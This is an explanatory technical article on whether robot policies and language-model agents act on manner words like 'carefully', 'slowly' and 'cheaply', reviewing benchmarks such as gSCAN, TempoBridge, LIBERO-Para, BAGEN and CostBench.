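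A language model can also write the reward as program code. "Carefully" then has to become something measurable, such as the speed of the hand or the force on the cup. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn descriptions of humanoid tasks into measurements and scores in a simulator. They then watched the runs and revised any definition that allowed unintended outcomes.

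The agent still has to find a policy that suits the reward. One method uses successor features. If φ(s) is the vector of features of a state, the successor features ψ of a policy are the expected discounted sum of φ over the states it visits. Suppose the first feature is 1 when the cup is on the table and the second is 1 when the hand is moving fast. A hurried policy might have ψ = (8, 4) and a careful one ψ = (6, 1). A reward that is linear in the features has the form r(s) = φ(s)·z, and the value of a policy is then ψ·z. With z = (1, 0), which ignores speed, the hurried policy has the higher value, 8 to 6. With z = (1, −1), where the −1 corresponds to the word "carefully", the careful policy has the higher value, 5 to 4.

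During pretraining, the agent draws many vectors z and learns a policy π_z for each, along with its successor features. Forward-backward representations do this with a single training objective. The model learns a backward vector B(s′), which describes state s′ as a possible destination, and a forward vector F(s, a, z), which summarises which states π_z will visit after action a in state s. Their product F·B approximates how often the policy will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The value of an action is F·z, and π_z takes the action with the highest value.

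The model converts a user's reward into z by linear regression, choosing the z that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s)·z)² over a sample of states. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting policy is optimal if the reward is exactly linear in the features. The proof assumes that pretraining has learned the policies and their successor features without error.

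If the features don't capture part of the reward, even an explicit weight on that part may have no effect. Suppose the user's reward is r_carry + w × r_care, where w is the weight on care. The vector is then z_carry + w × z_care. If r_care is uncorrelated with every feature in the data, z_care is zero, and the agent behaves the same way for every w, even if the user says that a spill is a thousand times worse than a delay.

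This problem affects BFM-Zero, the humanoid model that Li and colleagues pretrained. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that its backward vector depends only on the robot's own joints and the position, orientation and velocity of its body parts. Those quantities are enough to define a reward for moving a hand slowly, but not one that depends on an object or a contact force. A user therefore couldn't ask this robot to keep a cup full, only to move in a way that looks careful.

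Suppose the pretraining data included cups, and spills were more common when the hand moved fast. The regression would then turn a penalty for spilling partly into a penalty for speed, because speed is the closest thing to spilling that the features can represent. That might be good enough for carrying a cup of tea along a clear path. It would fail if the user wanted the robot to jump back from a falling knife without spilling.

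The features matter in pretraining as well. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these models use the features both to extract z and to train the policies. If no feature captures the tilt of the hand, z can't represent a request to keep the hand level, and none of the policies was trained specifically to do so.

Even when the features contain the right information, regression can give too little weight to rare states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, observe that it favours accuracy on the states that are most common in the data. Suppose the data contain 98 states with a fast hand, each with a reward of 0.2, and two with a slow hand, each with a reward of 1. If the only feature is +1 for fast and −1 for slow, the regression gives z = (98 ×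 0.2 − 2 × 1)/100 = 0.176. The reconstructed reward is 0.176 for fast states and −0.176 for slow ones, so the agent hurries, although the original reward was five times higher for slow states. A second feature with a constant value would fix this example, and real models have hundreds of features, but the bias towards common states remains wherever the fit is imperfect. Careful movements may well be rare in data from random exploration.

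Tu and colleagues start with the z given by the regression and adjust it so that the reconstructed rewards of the best states rise above those of the rest. This improved results on 18 of 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. With forward-backward features, success rose from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent on one maze but fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent on another. The adjusted reward is still a combination of the same features, so the method can restore emphasis lost in the regression but can't add information missing from the features.

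### Training on sentences and actions together

A vision-language-action model takes the sentence itself as input, so two instructions with the same goal can lead to different actions. Whether they do depends largely on the labelled demonstrations.

If half the operators in a set of demonstrations carry the cup slowly and half carry it quickly, but every label reads "carry the cup to the table", nothing in the data connects "carefully" with the slow motion. Adding the word to every label wouldn't help, because it would accompany both slow and fast motion. The network can learn from the demonstrations how "carefully" changes the motion only if some labels include the word and the motion in those demonstrations differs from the rest.

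Common datasets contain few commands with qualifiers. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) examined seven datasets and found that most commands are 3 to 15 words long. Almost none contain negations ("don't tilt it") or conditionals ("if it's full, go slowly"). In SCOUT, a navigation dataset, the adverbials are mostly directions such as "north" and "forward".

The network can also lose manner on the output side. Many VLAs produce actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words, and a separate program called a tokenizer compresses continuous motion into those tokens. *Lost in Reconstruction* tested how this compression affects 17 verbs, using 27,271 recordings of people operating a robot arm from the BridgeV2 dataset.

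Classifiers predicted the verb from the first and last images, from the motion, or from both, to test whether motion carries information about the verb that the result doesn't. Adding the motion to the images gave 0.059 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the images to the motion gave 0.282 more, where one bit is enough to settle an even choice between two options. The result of an action is therefore more informative about the verb, but motion adds some information of its own, chiefly for "move" and "put", whose end states can look alike.

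The second test compared three kinds of tokenizer, all designed to reproduce the motion accurately. The original motion contained 1.26 bits of information about the verb. The tokens always contained less, and the loss generally grew with stronger compression.

A small calculation suggests why. One of the tokenizers describes eight time steps of motion, with seven numbers per step, in seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. That leaves 56 bits for 56 numbers, an average of one bit per number, so the tokenizer has to discard a lot. Its training penalises errors according to their size, not their consequences. If the gripper opens one step too early, only one of the 56 numbers changes, but the cup may drop the last centimetre instead of being set down on the table.

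"Carefully" is probably more likely than a verb to be lost in compression. If compression blurs the difference between "fold" and "push", the policy can still use the camera images to work towards the right result. Careful and careless carrying often have the same result, so the policy has to preserve the difference in how it moves.

*Lost in Reconstruction* also proposes a remedy, a tokenizer called SALT. While SALT learns to reproduce the motion, a fixed language model has to reconstruct the written instruction from SALT's compressed output, so motions with different descriptions tend to get different tokens. A small VLA with SALT completed 71.9 per cent of 96 simulated runs, compared with 42.7 per cent for the same tokenizer without the language objective and 31.2 per cent for another tokenizer, FAST.

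These are success rates on four tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, and they don't measure whether the robot followed a qualifier. It is also unclear whether better-preserved verbs caused the improvement. On one measure, a classifier identifying verbs scored 39.1 with SALT's tokens, 37.3 with tokens trained without the language objective, and 53.0 with the original motion. SALT would help with "carefully" only if the training instructions contained the word, since otherwise the language objective wouldn't reward preserving the distinction. VLAs that output continuous motion avoid this compression, although some of them use tokens during pretraining.

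### Behaviour the agent cannot produce

Even if "carefully" reaches the policy intact, a sentence can select only behaviour that the agent can produce. Suppose an agent has learned a thousand ways to carry a cup, and the safest of them spills in one run out of ten. Without further training, no wording will bring the spill rate below that. Giving the agent a reward, a video or a target instead of a sentence would not remove this limit.

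This limit is hard to locate because an agent may be able to do things that its usual prompts don't produce. BFM-Zero's training included no object handling. Swaminathan and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and searched for inputs z that would make it climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and pass under it, or open a door while holding a cube. Their method proposes small changes to the joint movements, calculates which changes in z would roughly produce them, and tests the results in a simulator. It completed 20 of 30 runs across the three tasks. A search that varied z directly never lifted the shutter.

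The controller could therefore do more than rewards could get it to do, which fits the earlier evidence from searching for a better z. But this search had access to the exact state of the simulated objects and an ordered list of physical effects to achieve, and a user with one sentence has neither. Asadulaev and colleagues add that the policy for an inferred z may enter states that are rare in the pretraining data, where the model's value estimates are unreliable. If that data has no examples of carrying a full cup slowly, the agent may handle the request badly even though it has a z for it.

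A language-model agent keeps the user's words in the text it works from. When it chooses between three flights to Lisbon, "cheaply" is still in its input, next to the prices, so the word's meaning didn't have to be fixed by an encoder before the prices were known. A VLA also receives its instruction at every step, but it has to convert the words into motor commands, which it learned to do from recordings that seldom mention manner. The language-model agent's actions are text, such as a search query or a command, and its pretraining included a great deal of writing about doing things cheaply or carefully.

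The agent may still ignore a word in its context, and it can act only through its tools. If its search tool returns no prices, it can't compare fares. If it controls a robot through a command that accepts only an object and a destination, it can reason about how to carry a full cup, but the robot will receive only "cup, table" and carry the cup as it always does.

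## Do robots move slowly or carefully when told to?

A policy trained on recordings without words like "slowly" may still respond to them, because its vision-language model was pretrained on many examples of such words. Researchers can test this by giving a robot the same task with "quickly" and with "slowly" and measuring how the motion changes. An early version of the test used a simulated grid and networks that had not been pretrained on language.

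### "Cautiously" in a grid world

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which an agent receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" and must produce a list of actions. It can walk, push, pull, stay where it is, or turn left or right. Each adverb has an exact definition. "Hesitantly" means staying put for one action after every step. "Cautiously" means turning left, right, right and left again to look both ways before every step, so each step takes five actions instead of one.

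The agent ends on the same square whether or not it looks both ways. Ruis and colleagues counted a run as correct only if every action was right, so the score depends on how the agent moves as well as where it ends up. But looking both ways doesn't protect the agent from anything, because nothing else in the grid moves on its own. The test measures whether a network can learn a rule for a word, and doesn't require it to judge how much safety is worth.

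The training set contained more than 300,000 demonstrations, of which only a few included "cautiously". The network got none of the test commands right with one such example, 0.47 per cent with 5, 2.04 per cent with 10 and 4.63 per cent with 50. It scored 97.7 per cent on commands it had seen in training but had to carry out in new grids.

The network had no prior knowledge of what "cautiously" means, and even fifty examples were only about one in 6,000 of those it trained on. Its failure on a second test is harder to explain by a lack of examples. The training set had 66,229 demonstrations with "while spinning" and 68,700 with "pull", but none with both. When told to pull something while spinning, the network was right 22.7 per cent of the time.

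A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, nearly solved five of the benchmark's eight test sets. Their model was a transformer that used the command to update its representation of the grid, and vice versa. It scored at least 99 per cent on tests such as picking out a red square when no target in training had been a red square. But it still scored zero on "cautiously" after seeing one example of it in training, and it scored 22.2 per cent on pulling while spinning, no better than the original network.

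The agent still finished on the right square for 97.9 per cent of the "cautiously" commands and 88.2 per cent of the spinning ones, so it usually reached the target without moving in the way it was told to. Qiu and colleagues point out that "cautiously" has the same meaning in gSCAN whatever the grid looks like, so the remaining difficulty probably wasn't in connecting words to what the agent sees. The model could find the target and had learned the verb, but it couldn't apply a manner to a verb when it had rarely or never seen the two together.

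### "Quickly" and "slowly" on forty tasks

Lee and colleagues tested the words "quickly" and "slowly" on a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for LIBERO, using 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. Twenty-seven of the tasks have two stages, such as picking up a bowl and putting it down. Each of these got two instructions, one with "quickly" for the first stage and "slowly" for the second, and one with the words swapped. The other 13 tasks have a single stage, and each got one "quickly" and one "slowly" instruction. They ran each of the 80 instructions ten times with each method, for 800 runs per method.

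Lee and colleagues measured the speed of the arm's tool. They discarded the first and last quarter of the speed readings in each stage and averaged the rest. A two-stage run counts as compliant if the "quickly" stage is faster than the "slowly" stage. For single-stage tasks, they compared each successful run with successful runs given the opposite word, using the same starting positions and random seeds. Failed runs don't count towards compliance.

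The unmodified π0.5 completed the task in 93.6 per cent of runs, but complied with the instruction in only 52.6 per cent of the comparable successes. A robot whose speeds did not depend on the instruction would score about 50 per cent. For example, an arm that always reaches for the bowl at 20 centimetres per second and carries it at 15 would comply when told to move quickly first and slowly second, and fail when the order was reversed.

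The figure comes from about 740 comparable runs. Chance alone could easily move it by two or three points, so it is consistent with no effect. A larger test of 3,200 runs, using other expressions such as "rapidly" and "at a slower pace", gave 53.5 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for that result, although runs of the same task resemble one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. The words may have affected π0.5 slightly, but not enough for a user to rely on.

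### Connecting the words to the arm

TempoBridge, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, leaves π0.5 unchanged and adds three components to it.

The first is a readout that detects words about pace. It runs the instruction, without an image, through the vision-language model inside π0.5 and takes each token's vector of 2,048 numbers after the twelfth layer. Lee and colleagues put "quickly" in front of 30 instructions from other LIBERO tasks and averaged the vectors for that word to get a prototype for "fast". They made a prototype for "slow" the same way, using "slowly".

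The readout then compares every token of a new instruction with both prototypes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A token counts as "fast" if it is closer to the fast prototype than to the slow one and its similarity to the fast prototype exceeds a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the average similarity for the cue word and the average for ordinary words. If no token passes either threshold, the readout returns "normal".

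An instruction such as "quickly pick up the bowl, then slowly place it" also requires the system to detect when the picking up has finished. A small recurrent network, the phase router, does this from the camera features and the position of the arm. Each time the policy plans its next movements, the router estimates the chance h that the second stage is starting now, given that it hasn't started already. The chance that it has started by then is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − h) so far. If the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, this chance is 0.10, then 0.28, then 0.57, and the router changes stage at the third estimate because the chance has passed one half. Lee and colleagues trained the router on 40 existing demonstrations that had no speed labels, after marking roughly where the first stage ended in each.

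The last component multiplies the arm's movement commands by 1.3 for "fast" and by 0.7 for "slow", and leaves the rotation and gripper commands unchanged. The typical fast stage was 1.58 times as fast as the slow one, a little less than the multipliers' ratio of 1.86, probably because the policy observes the arm's new position and replans.

The scores in the table are percentages. The last column shows the share of all runs that both completed the task and complied.

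| Words in the instruction | Policy | Task success | Compliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quickly", "slowly" | π0.5 | 93.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| "Quickly", "slowly" | π0.5 with TempoBridge | 92.9 | 89.7 | 82.0 |
| Other expressions | π0.5 | 95.1 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Other expressions | π0.5 with TempoBridge | 92.3 | 80.1 | 72.9 |

π0.5 could therefore do what the words asked. The same policy, with its commands scaled up or down, usually finished the task at either speed. The price was small. Success fell by 0.7 points with "quickly" and "slowly", which is within the noise, and by 2.8 points over the 3,200 runs with other expressions, which may be a real cost.

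Lee and colleagues repeated the two-stage test on a real robot arm with three tasks, such as putting a white mug on a green coaster. With TempoBridge, the stage labelled "quickly" had the higher median speed in all three tasks, and swapping the words made the other stage faster. The unmodified policy showed smaller and less consistent changes.

The readout was built only from "quickly" and "slowly", but it also did very well on other words that refer directly to speed. It classified "rapidly" and "swiftly" as fast 98.3 per cent of the time and "at a slower pace" as slow 95.0 per cent of the time. It classified "carefully" as slow only 57.9 per cent of the time. When it misses "carefully" and no other word in the instruction indicates speed, the arm moves at its normal speed.

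Lee and colleagues suggest that "carefully" is harder because its connection with speed is indirect. The readout was arguably partly right, since it checks whether a word's vector is close to that of "slowly", and the two words don't mean the same thing. A careful robot might grip more softly or keep further from the edge of the table without slowing down. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstands "carefully", and better evidence that a system that can only adjust speed can't capture the word's full meaning.

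These results come from one base policy, and its LIBERO training had no labels for tempo. Compliance also depends only on the direction of the change, so a stage that is one per cent slower counts as much as one that is half as fast. For TempoBridge, the ratio of 1.58 shows that the change was more than marginal. The lenient measure makes the unmodified policy's result look worse, since π0.5 did little better than chance on a test that any consistent slowing would have passed. Nobody measured spills, collisions or force, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slower runs were any safer.

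### "Carefully" as a command and as noise

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, also added words such as "carefully" to LIBERO instructions, but to test whether a policy still works when someone rewords its instruction without changing the meaning. They produced 4,092 paraphrases of 43 types from ten instructions. For example, they reworded "turn on the stove" as "turn on the range", "is the stove heating up?" and "carefully turn on the stove".

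Across seven versions of current policies, success fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points when instructions were paraphrased. Added adverbs contributed little to this drop, which came mostly from new names for objects. Average success was 95.0 per cent with the original instructions and 90.8 per cent when the paraphrase only added an adverb such as "carefully", "gently" or "slowly". It was about 70 to 72 per cent when the paraphrase only replaced the object's name with a synonym.

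To check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, 15 people judged whether those in a random sample of 205 would lead to the same successful behaviour as the original wording. A majority said yes for all but one. About a tenth of all the paraphrases contain an added adverb, so the sample probably included around twenty of these. The judges had good reason to accept them, since carefully turning on a stove still leaves it on, but their agreement about success doesn't establish that the new instruction asks for the same motion.

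The benchmark's measure of difficulty rests on the same assumption. Part of it scores how similar each important word in the original instruction is to its closest match in the paraphrase. Extra words in the paraphrase can't lower this score, so "carefully turn on the stove" is at a distance of zero from "turn on the stove" on that part of the measure.

A robot that turns on the stove in exactly the same way with and without "carefully" gets full marks in LIBERO-Para but fails to comply in Lee and colleagues' sense. A robot that slows down and still turns on the stove in time does well on both benchmarks. The first robot's results differ because LIBERO-Para scores only success, while Lee and colleagues also score compliance. A developer who looks only at success will regard a robot's failure to respond to "carefully" as a strength.

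This could do harm if developers train policies to score well on paraphrases. An obvious way to do so is to add reworded instructions to existing demonstrations. If "carefully turn on the stove" is paired with a recording of ordinary motion, the policy learns to ignore "carefully". Kim and colleagues didn't try this. Anyone who does could leave the adverbs out, or pair them only with recordings of motion that matches them.

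LIBERO-Para also does not show whether the adverbs slowed any of the robots. Kim and colleagues found that in about 80 to 96 per cent of failures the arm strayed far from the usual successful path, as if the robot had chosen a different task. But they compared paths using dynamic time warping, which matches two paths even when one takes longer than the other. A robot that followed the usual path at half speed would therefore look much the same as one that followed it at full speed.

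### Is the word not understood, or understood and not acted on?

The readout in TempoBridge is evidence that π0.5 represents the meaning of words about pace to some extent. A prototype made from "quickly" also identified "rapidly" and "swiftly", because their vectors were close to it even though the words are spelled differently. This shows that the vision-language model represents fast and slow words differently. But the readout used a separate pass through the network with no image, so it doesn't show how much of that difference reaches the part of the network that generates motion.

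Experiments that alter a network's internal activations come closer to answering this. According to Lee and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) showed that concepts such as "slow" survive robot training and still causally affect the arm's motion. Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for internal features associated with particular words, then overrode the features' activations with chosen values. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says this kind of steering can change the speed and height of a robot's movements.

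So activating the concept inside the model can change how the arm moves. This steering doesn't show that an instruction normally works the same way, because an experimenter can set an activation much higher than the word "slowly" ever would.

Experiments with objects show that a model can represent a word and still rarely act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, π0.5 went for the new object in 13.0 per cent of runs and the original one in 86.5 per cent. GR00T N1.7 went for the new object in 1.3 per cent. On real robots, the two models went for the new object in 10.8 and 4.2 per cent of runs, respectively. Two world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images, did no better.

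Jiang and colleagues could still identify the requested object almost perfectly by applying linear probes to the networks' internal activity. This is not surprising, because the probes read the vectors of the instruction itself, which contain the object's name. The result rules out that the networks had lost the name, but it provides little evidence about whether they had connected the name with the right object on the table.

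Jiang and colleagues also converted the activity of each layer into a provisional action, and found that changing the instruction changed these actions. So the words had some influence on how the network calculated the motion, even though changing them seldom sent the arm to the new object. They also traced the network's attention in one example. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the word for the new target was still linked mainly to the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. The network had kept the new word but attached it to the wrong object, though Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this misplaced attention caused the error.

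Instructions seem to compete with the scene for influence over what a robot does. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from LIBERO, and π0.5 completed 51.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with 96.9 per cent with instructions. They then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns new but feasible tasks to familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2 per cent of runs and the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9 per cent.

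The most telling test was to remove the object used in the learned task. With the same instructions, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the average over three policies rose from 20 to 40 per cent. Part of this gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from, but the robots could evidently carry out many of these instructions.

A robot's usual speed may compete with "slowly" in a similar way, although nobody can remove it from the scene. Lee and colleagues' results hint at this. In both of their tests, the unmodified π0.5 complied most often on LIBERO-Goal, with 57.8 and 61.2 per cent, compared with 48.9 to 54.4 per cent on the other three groups of tasks. All the tasks in LIBERO-Goal start from the same scene, so the policy has to use the instruction to identify the task. Fang and colleagues found that it completed only 10.2 per cent of them without instructions.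 Perhaps a policy that depends on the instruction to choose its task is also more sensitive to the rest of the sentence. However, the difference is small, and LIBERO-Goal differs from the other groups in other ways too.

One remedy for a word's weak effect is to amplify it. Fang and colleagues calculate one action with the instruction, a_with, and another from the image alone, a_without. The robot then carries out a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), where an ω above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect. Without further training, this raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent. With a separately trained policy for the image-only action, the rate reached 21.7 per cent.

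They did this for tasks and objects, but the same idea could be applied to a single word. If the arm moves 10 millimetres per step without "slowly" in the instruction and 9.8 with it, then ω = 5 gives 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 9 millimetres. If the word has no effect or speeds the arm up, no value of ω above 1 will help. π0.5's compliance of 52.6 per cent suggests there may be little effect to amplify.

Some policies may have trouble understanding modifiers. *Nouns, Not Modifiers* tested OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, on 20 simulated scenes. OpenVLA was correct 90.0 per cent of the time when the instruction named an object, but only 52.5 per cent when the instruction identified an object by its distance and 47.5 per cent when the instruction used a spatial word. It scored 15 per cent on "left" and 80 per cent on "right" because it mostly went right whatever the word was. Its average was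 therefore close to 50 per cent, just as an arm with fixed speeds would average about 50 per cent on "quickly" and "slowly".

In 93 per cent of its failures, OpenVLA reached for the wrong can rather than the unrelated object. It identified the kind of object but failed to apply the modifier. Without examining the network's internals, we can't tell whether the policy is unable to interpret "left" or interprets it but still moves to the right because of a learned tendency.

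π0.5 is better described as understanding words about pace but not acting on them. Its vision-language model separates fast words from slow ones, the arm can complete the tasks at both speeds, and steering experiments on policies of this kind have found that the concept causally affects the motion. The speed information is also unlikely to be lost when actions are compressed, because π0.5 generates continuous motion. The instruction alone does not seem to connect the word strongly enough to the arm's speed. The evidence on "carefully" is much thinner, because these studies measured no aspect of care except speed.

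### Did the demonstrations ever vary in manner?

Someone who builds robot policies could object that this test is unfair. *TempoVLA* (2026) states that a policy's speed is "silently inherited from its demonstration data", whatever kind of network produces the actions. Kim and colleagues observe that the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations follow a single fixed path for each task. Such data give the network nothing to connect with "slowly", so one would predict a compliance score near 50 per cent from the data alone.

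This explains the result well and is a good reason not to generalise from it. Lee and colleagues have shown that π0.5 didn't learn to obey words about pace from data that never taught them, which leaves open whether it could learn from better data. The explanation is less convincing as a defence of the policies. Researchers build robots on vision-language models in the hope that knowledge from text and images will carry over to instructions that the demonstrations don't cover, and for pace it hardly did.

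The results with objects also show that variation in the data isn't enough by itself. All the objects that Jiang and colleagues asked for in simulation appeared somewhere in the training set, but each scene came with its own target, so the policy could learn to choose the target from the scene. The same could happen with manner. If a developer collected slow demonstrations in a kitchen full of glasses and fast ones in a warehouse, the policy could infer the right speed from the room and ignore words like "slowly", even if every demonstration was labeled correctly. To prevent this, the developer would need slow and fast demonstrations of the same task in the same scene.

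Narrow fine-tuning may make models less responsive to words like "slowly". Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 represented instructions naming the same object similarly before fine-tuning, but that afterwards its middle layers grouped instructions mainly by scene. Lee and colleagues tested only versions of π0.5 adapted to particular tasks, so the original model might respond more to "slowly" than theirs did.

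Freezing the language model during fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, at least for paraphrases. Kim and colleagues froze the vision-language part of π0.5 and trained only the part that generates actions. Compared with training the whole model, this lowered success from 97.6 to 78.6 per cent on the original instructions and from 71.4 to 39.1 per cent on the paraphrases. The action part evidently has to learn how to use the language part's representations, and it doesn't learn this from a few demonstrations with fixed wording.

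The gSCAN results suggest how much robots could learn from better demonstrations. In gSCAN, demonstrations showed the same verbs performed in different, labelled manners in similar grids. Qiu and colleagues' model was right 99.95 per cent of the time on commands covered in training, including those with manner words such as "hesitantly". It failed when it had to combine a familiar manner with a verb that had never appeared with it. A robot trained on richer labels might likewise learn to carry and pour slowly, but still wipe at its usual speed when told to wipe slowly. Pretraining on language may reduce this problem, because a vision-language model has seen "slowly" with thousands of verbs, but it has seen them in text and images, not in motor commands.

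TempoBridge avoids the problem because multiplying a movement by 0.7 slows it down whatever the verb is. This works for pace because one number can control it. But "carefully" may mean gripping a glass more softly, keeping it level and staying away from the edge of the table, and no single multiplier makes a robot do all three.

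## Do language-model agents work cheaply or carefully when told to?

Language-model agents avoid several of the problems that keep a robot from following an instruction to act "slowly", but they can still spend too much when they understand an instruction to work "cheaply".

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon cheaply. The agent has to know what each option costs, including bags and transfers, and what its own searches cost if the user pays for them. It has to find the combination of flight, hotel and transfer with the lowest total. If the cheapest trip is also the least comfortable, it has to judge how much comfort the user would give up for the saving. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. It might add up prices correctly but book a nine-hour journey to save £5, or judge sensibly what the user would put up with but miss the lowest fare.

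### Knowing what a task will cost

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents know how much of a budget they are about to use. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They solved box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), answered questions with a search tool (Search-R1), fixed reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench) and managed a simulated warehouse's stock for 24 weeks. In the first three tasks, the budget was the agent's own computing, mainly in tokens. In the warehouse, it was money, time and storage space.

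Each agent first did the task without a spending limit while the researchers recorded what it used. They then replayed the record up to each turn, told the agent its total so far and asked how much more it would need. The agent could give a range or answer that it could no longer finish within the budget.

A range scores 0 if it doesn't contain the amount the agent actually still needs. Otherwise the score is 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to that amount. If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, "900 to 1,100" scores 0.8, "600 to 1,400" scores 0.2 and "600 to 900" scores 0. An agent therefore can't do well by always giving a very wide range.

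Even in successful runs, the agents' ranges usually missed the true cost. On SWE-bench they contained it 44.3 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The best result in any environment was 50.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the agents underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

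This optimism affects some requests more than others. If an agent underestimates the cost of every plan by 30 per cent, it still ranks the plans correctly and can choose the cheapest. But if the user has said "spend no more than £5", the same agent will start a job that it expects to cost £4 but that will cost £5.71. The errors in BAGEN weren't uniform, so they could also make the rankings wrong, although the researchers didn't ask the agents to compare plans.

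In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates with those from a formula that assumes the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. The agents' estimates of storage use were generally more accurate than the formula's, but their estimates of money were often no better.

Agents that did better at the tasks were not always better at predicting their own costs. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8 against 71.1 per cent), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1 against 36.5 per cent).

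Training helped with part of the problem. Supervised examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5 to about 90 per cent at predicting whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle. Predicting how much of a resource it would use was harder, and after further reinforcement learning only 47 per cent of its predicted ranges contained the true amount. When the researchers trained models on one task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score. What models learn about resource use seems to be largely specific to the task, which is a problem for an agent that has to handle many kinds of task.

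The agents were also slow to predict their own failure. In failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Most changed their prediction only in the last fifth of the run.

Their warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the agent declared success impossible would save between 28 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64 per cent (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. It would also stop some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the extra tokens needed to ask the agent for an estimate at every turn, including in successful runs.

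Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on how much a finished task is worth. Suppose 100 tasks cost £1 each and 40 of them fail. If early stopping halves the cost of the failures and loses three successes, the user saves £20, or about £6.67 for each lost success. A user might accept that for summaries of old newsletters, but probably not for bug fixes in a payment system. The rule stops the run in both cases because it doesn't factor in how many successes the user would give up for the saving.

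### Finding the cheapest plan

An agent that can't predict costs may still choose well if someone gives it a price list. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents such a list for travel-planning tasks, including finding a place to stay, transport and somewhere to eat. Each task has several steps, such as identifying the user's preferences, searching for candidates, filtering them and choosing one.

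Each step has a tool that costs between 15 and 25 units. Other tools combine consecutive steps and cost the sum of their parts plus a small random amount, which can be negative, so combining steps can raise or lower the total cost. To find the cheapest plan, the agent has to compare the ways of dividing the steps among tools. Five steps allow 2⁴ = 16 divisions, but the researchers removed the tool that does everything at once, which leaves 15. Eight steps leave 127. In one example, a plan with two tools costs 40.73 + 42.67 = 83.40, and a plan with three tools costs 22.22 + 38.55 + 23.56 = 84.33.

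CostBench tests whether an agent can find the cheapest plan when it is given the exact costs and explicitly told to minimise them. All the plans lead to the same result, so the agent never has to sacrifice quality.

The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. With five steps, GPT-5 used exactly the cheapest sequence of tools in 95.5 per cent of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 in 59.8 per cent and GPT-4o in 13.7 per cent. Always picking the tool with the lowest cost per step produced the cheapest sequence in 10.8 per cent. With eight steps, GPT-5 fell to 74.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 35.2 per cent.

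Models that listed more of the possible plans before choosing tended to do better, and they listed a smaller share as the tasks grew longer. Liu and colleagues also gave models abstract examples that listed every plan, but the models often failed to list every plan on the real tasks.

The failures were less expensive than these match rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the cheapest plan in nearly two-thirds of the eight-step tasks, but on average it overspent by only 0.127 units. An eight-step plan costs about 160 units on average, so the excess was less than a tenth of one per cent. Even the simple rule overspent by only 0.524 units.

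GPT-5 found the cheapest plan twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but overspent by more, 0.311 units on average, because it occasionally called a tool it didn't need. When the researchers excluded the tasks with redundant calls, its excess fell to 0.029. One unnecessary call costs at least 15 units, far more than an agent usually loses by choosing a slightly worse combination of steps. For a user who cares about the bill, whether the agent repeats work or carries on after it has finished therefore matters more than whether it found the very best plan.

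The models also found the cheapest plan more often when the researchers increased the cost differences between plans, so an agent that misses a saving of 0.1 per cent may still notice one of 20 per cent.

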